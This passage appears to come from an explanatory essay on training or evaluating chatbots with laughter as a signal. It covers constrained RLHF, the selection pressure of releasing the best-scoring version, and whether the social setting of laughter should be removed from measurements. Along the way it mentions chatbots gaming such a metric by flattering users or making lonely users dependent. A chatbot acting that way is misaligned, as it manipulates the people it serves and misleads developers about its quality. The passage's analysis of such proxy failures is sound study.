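Someone still has to choose the threshold and measure whether a reply passes. In one experiment, *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) required 70% of the helpfulness gain that its own reward model estimated was available, but it warns that this is not an independently set minimum for people's welfare. A strict accuracy grader may also reject ironic jokes because they are literally false. Even a perfect threshold would only keep out bad answers. Among the replies that pass, a warm one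 could still beat a funny one, so a constraint has to be used alongside the corrections for social setting.

### Training on laughter or only testing with it

A developer can train a chatbot on other signals and use laughter only to test it. Because the training doesn't directly reward laughs, any link between laughter and funniness is more likely to survive. Han and colleagues recommend a similar use for their heart predictor, which would help decide which versions to release. They would combine it with checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, because on its own it would mostly reward a positive tone.

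But releasing whichever version scores highest also optimises for the score. The best of ten versions will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If laughter depends on funniness and sociality with the earlier illustrative coefficients of 0.3 and 0.6, that version will on average be about 0.5 standard deviations above the mean in funniness and 0.9 in sociality. Engineers also learn which changes raise the score and make more of them, so a test that guides every release gradually becomes a training signal, with engineers making the changes.

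*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends evaluating the final system with human judgements not used in training, safety tests, and prompts designed to cause failures. For humour, people who read the jokes alone could supply those judgements. If laughs rise between versions but these private ratings don't, the developer should check for flattery, chuckles or a change in who uses the chatbot before concluding that the jokes are funnier.

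### When the company is part of the joke

All these methods treat the effect of company as a distortion, and some philosophers would object. *How is laughter social?* (2021) quotes John Morreall, who argues that the natural setting for humour is a group. He cites Kierkegaard, who asked a friend whether he really laughed when alone, and Henri Bergson, who wrote that laughter "appears to stand in need of an echo". Morreall also describes setbacks that seem funny only when recounted later. If he is right, a person reading jokes alone in a laboratory misses part of the comedy, and a reward based on that person's reactions would leave out something users value.

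The objection is strongest against removing the interaction between joke and setting. An in-joke is funny because of who is there, so averaging over strangers and solitary readers would lower its score. Removing the effect a setting has on all jokes equally is less of a problem. If being among friends adds 40 points to every joke, subtracting those points doesn't change which joke is best among friends.

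For joke writing, the objection therefore affects which setting to test in, but that setting should still be the same for every joke being compared. Someone writing for the stage should compare jokes in front of live audiences of similar size, and someone writing captions for phones should test them on people reading alone.

The social setting of laughter matters most for companionship. A lonely user may care more about laughing with someone than about the quality of the jokes, and a companion chatbot that told excellent jokes coldly would be a failure. But developers can't tell from the number of laughs whether the chatbot is good company or is flattering users or making them dependent. They would have to ask users, weeks later and away from the chatbot, whether it had been good for them.

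An AI tutor can be judged by how much its pupils learn rather than how amused they are. Shared laughter may help pupils learn, and Addyman's team cites an experiment in which it helped 18-month-olds learn by watching. A developer can test this directly by checking what pupils remember a week later, and keep the jokes that help.
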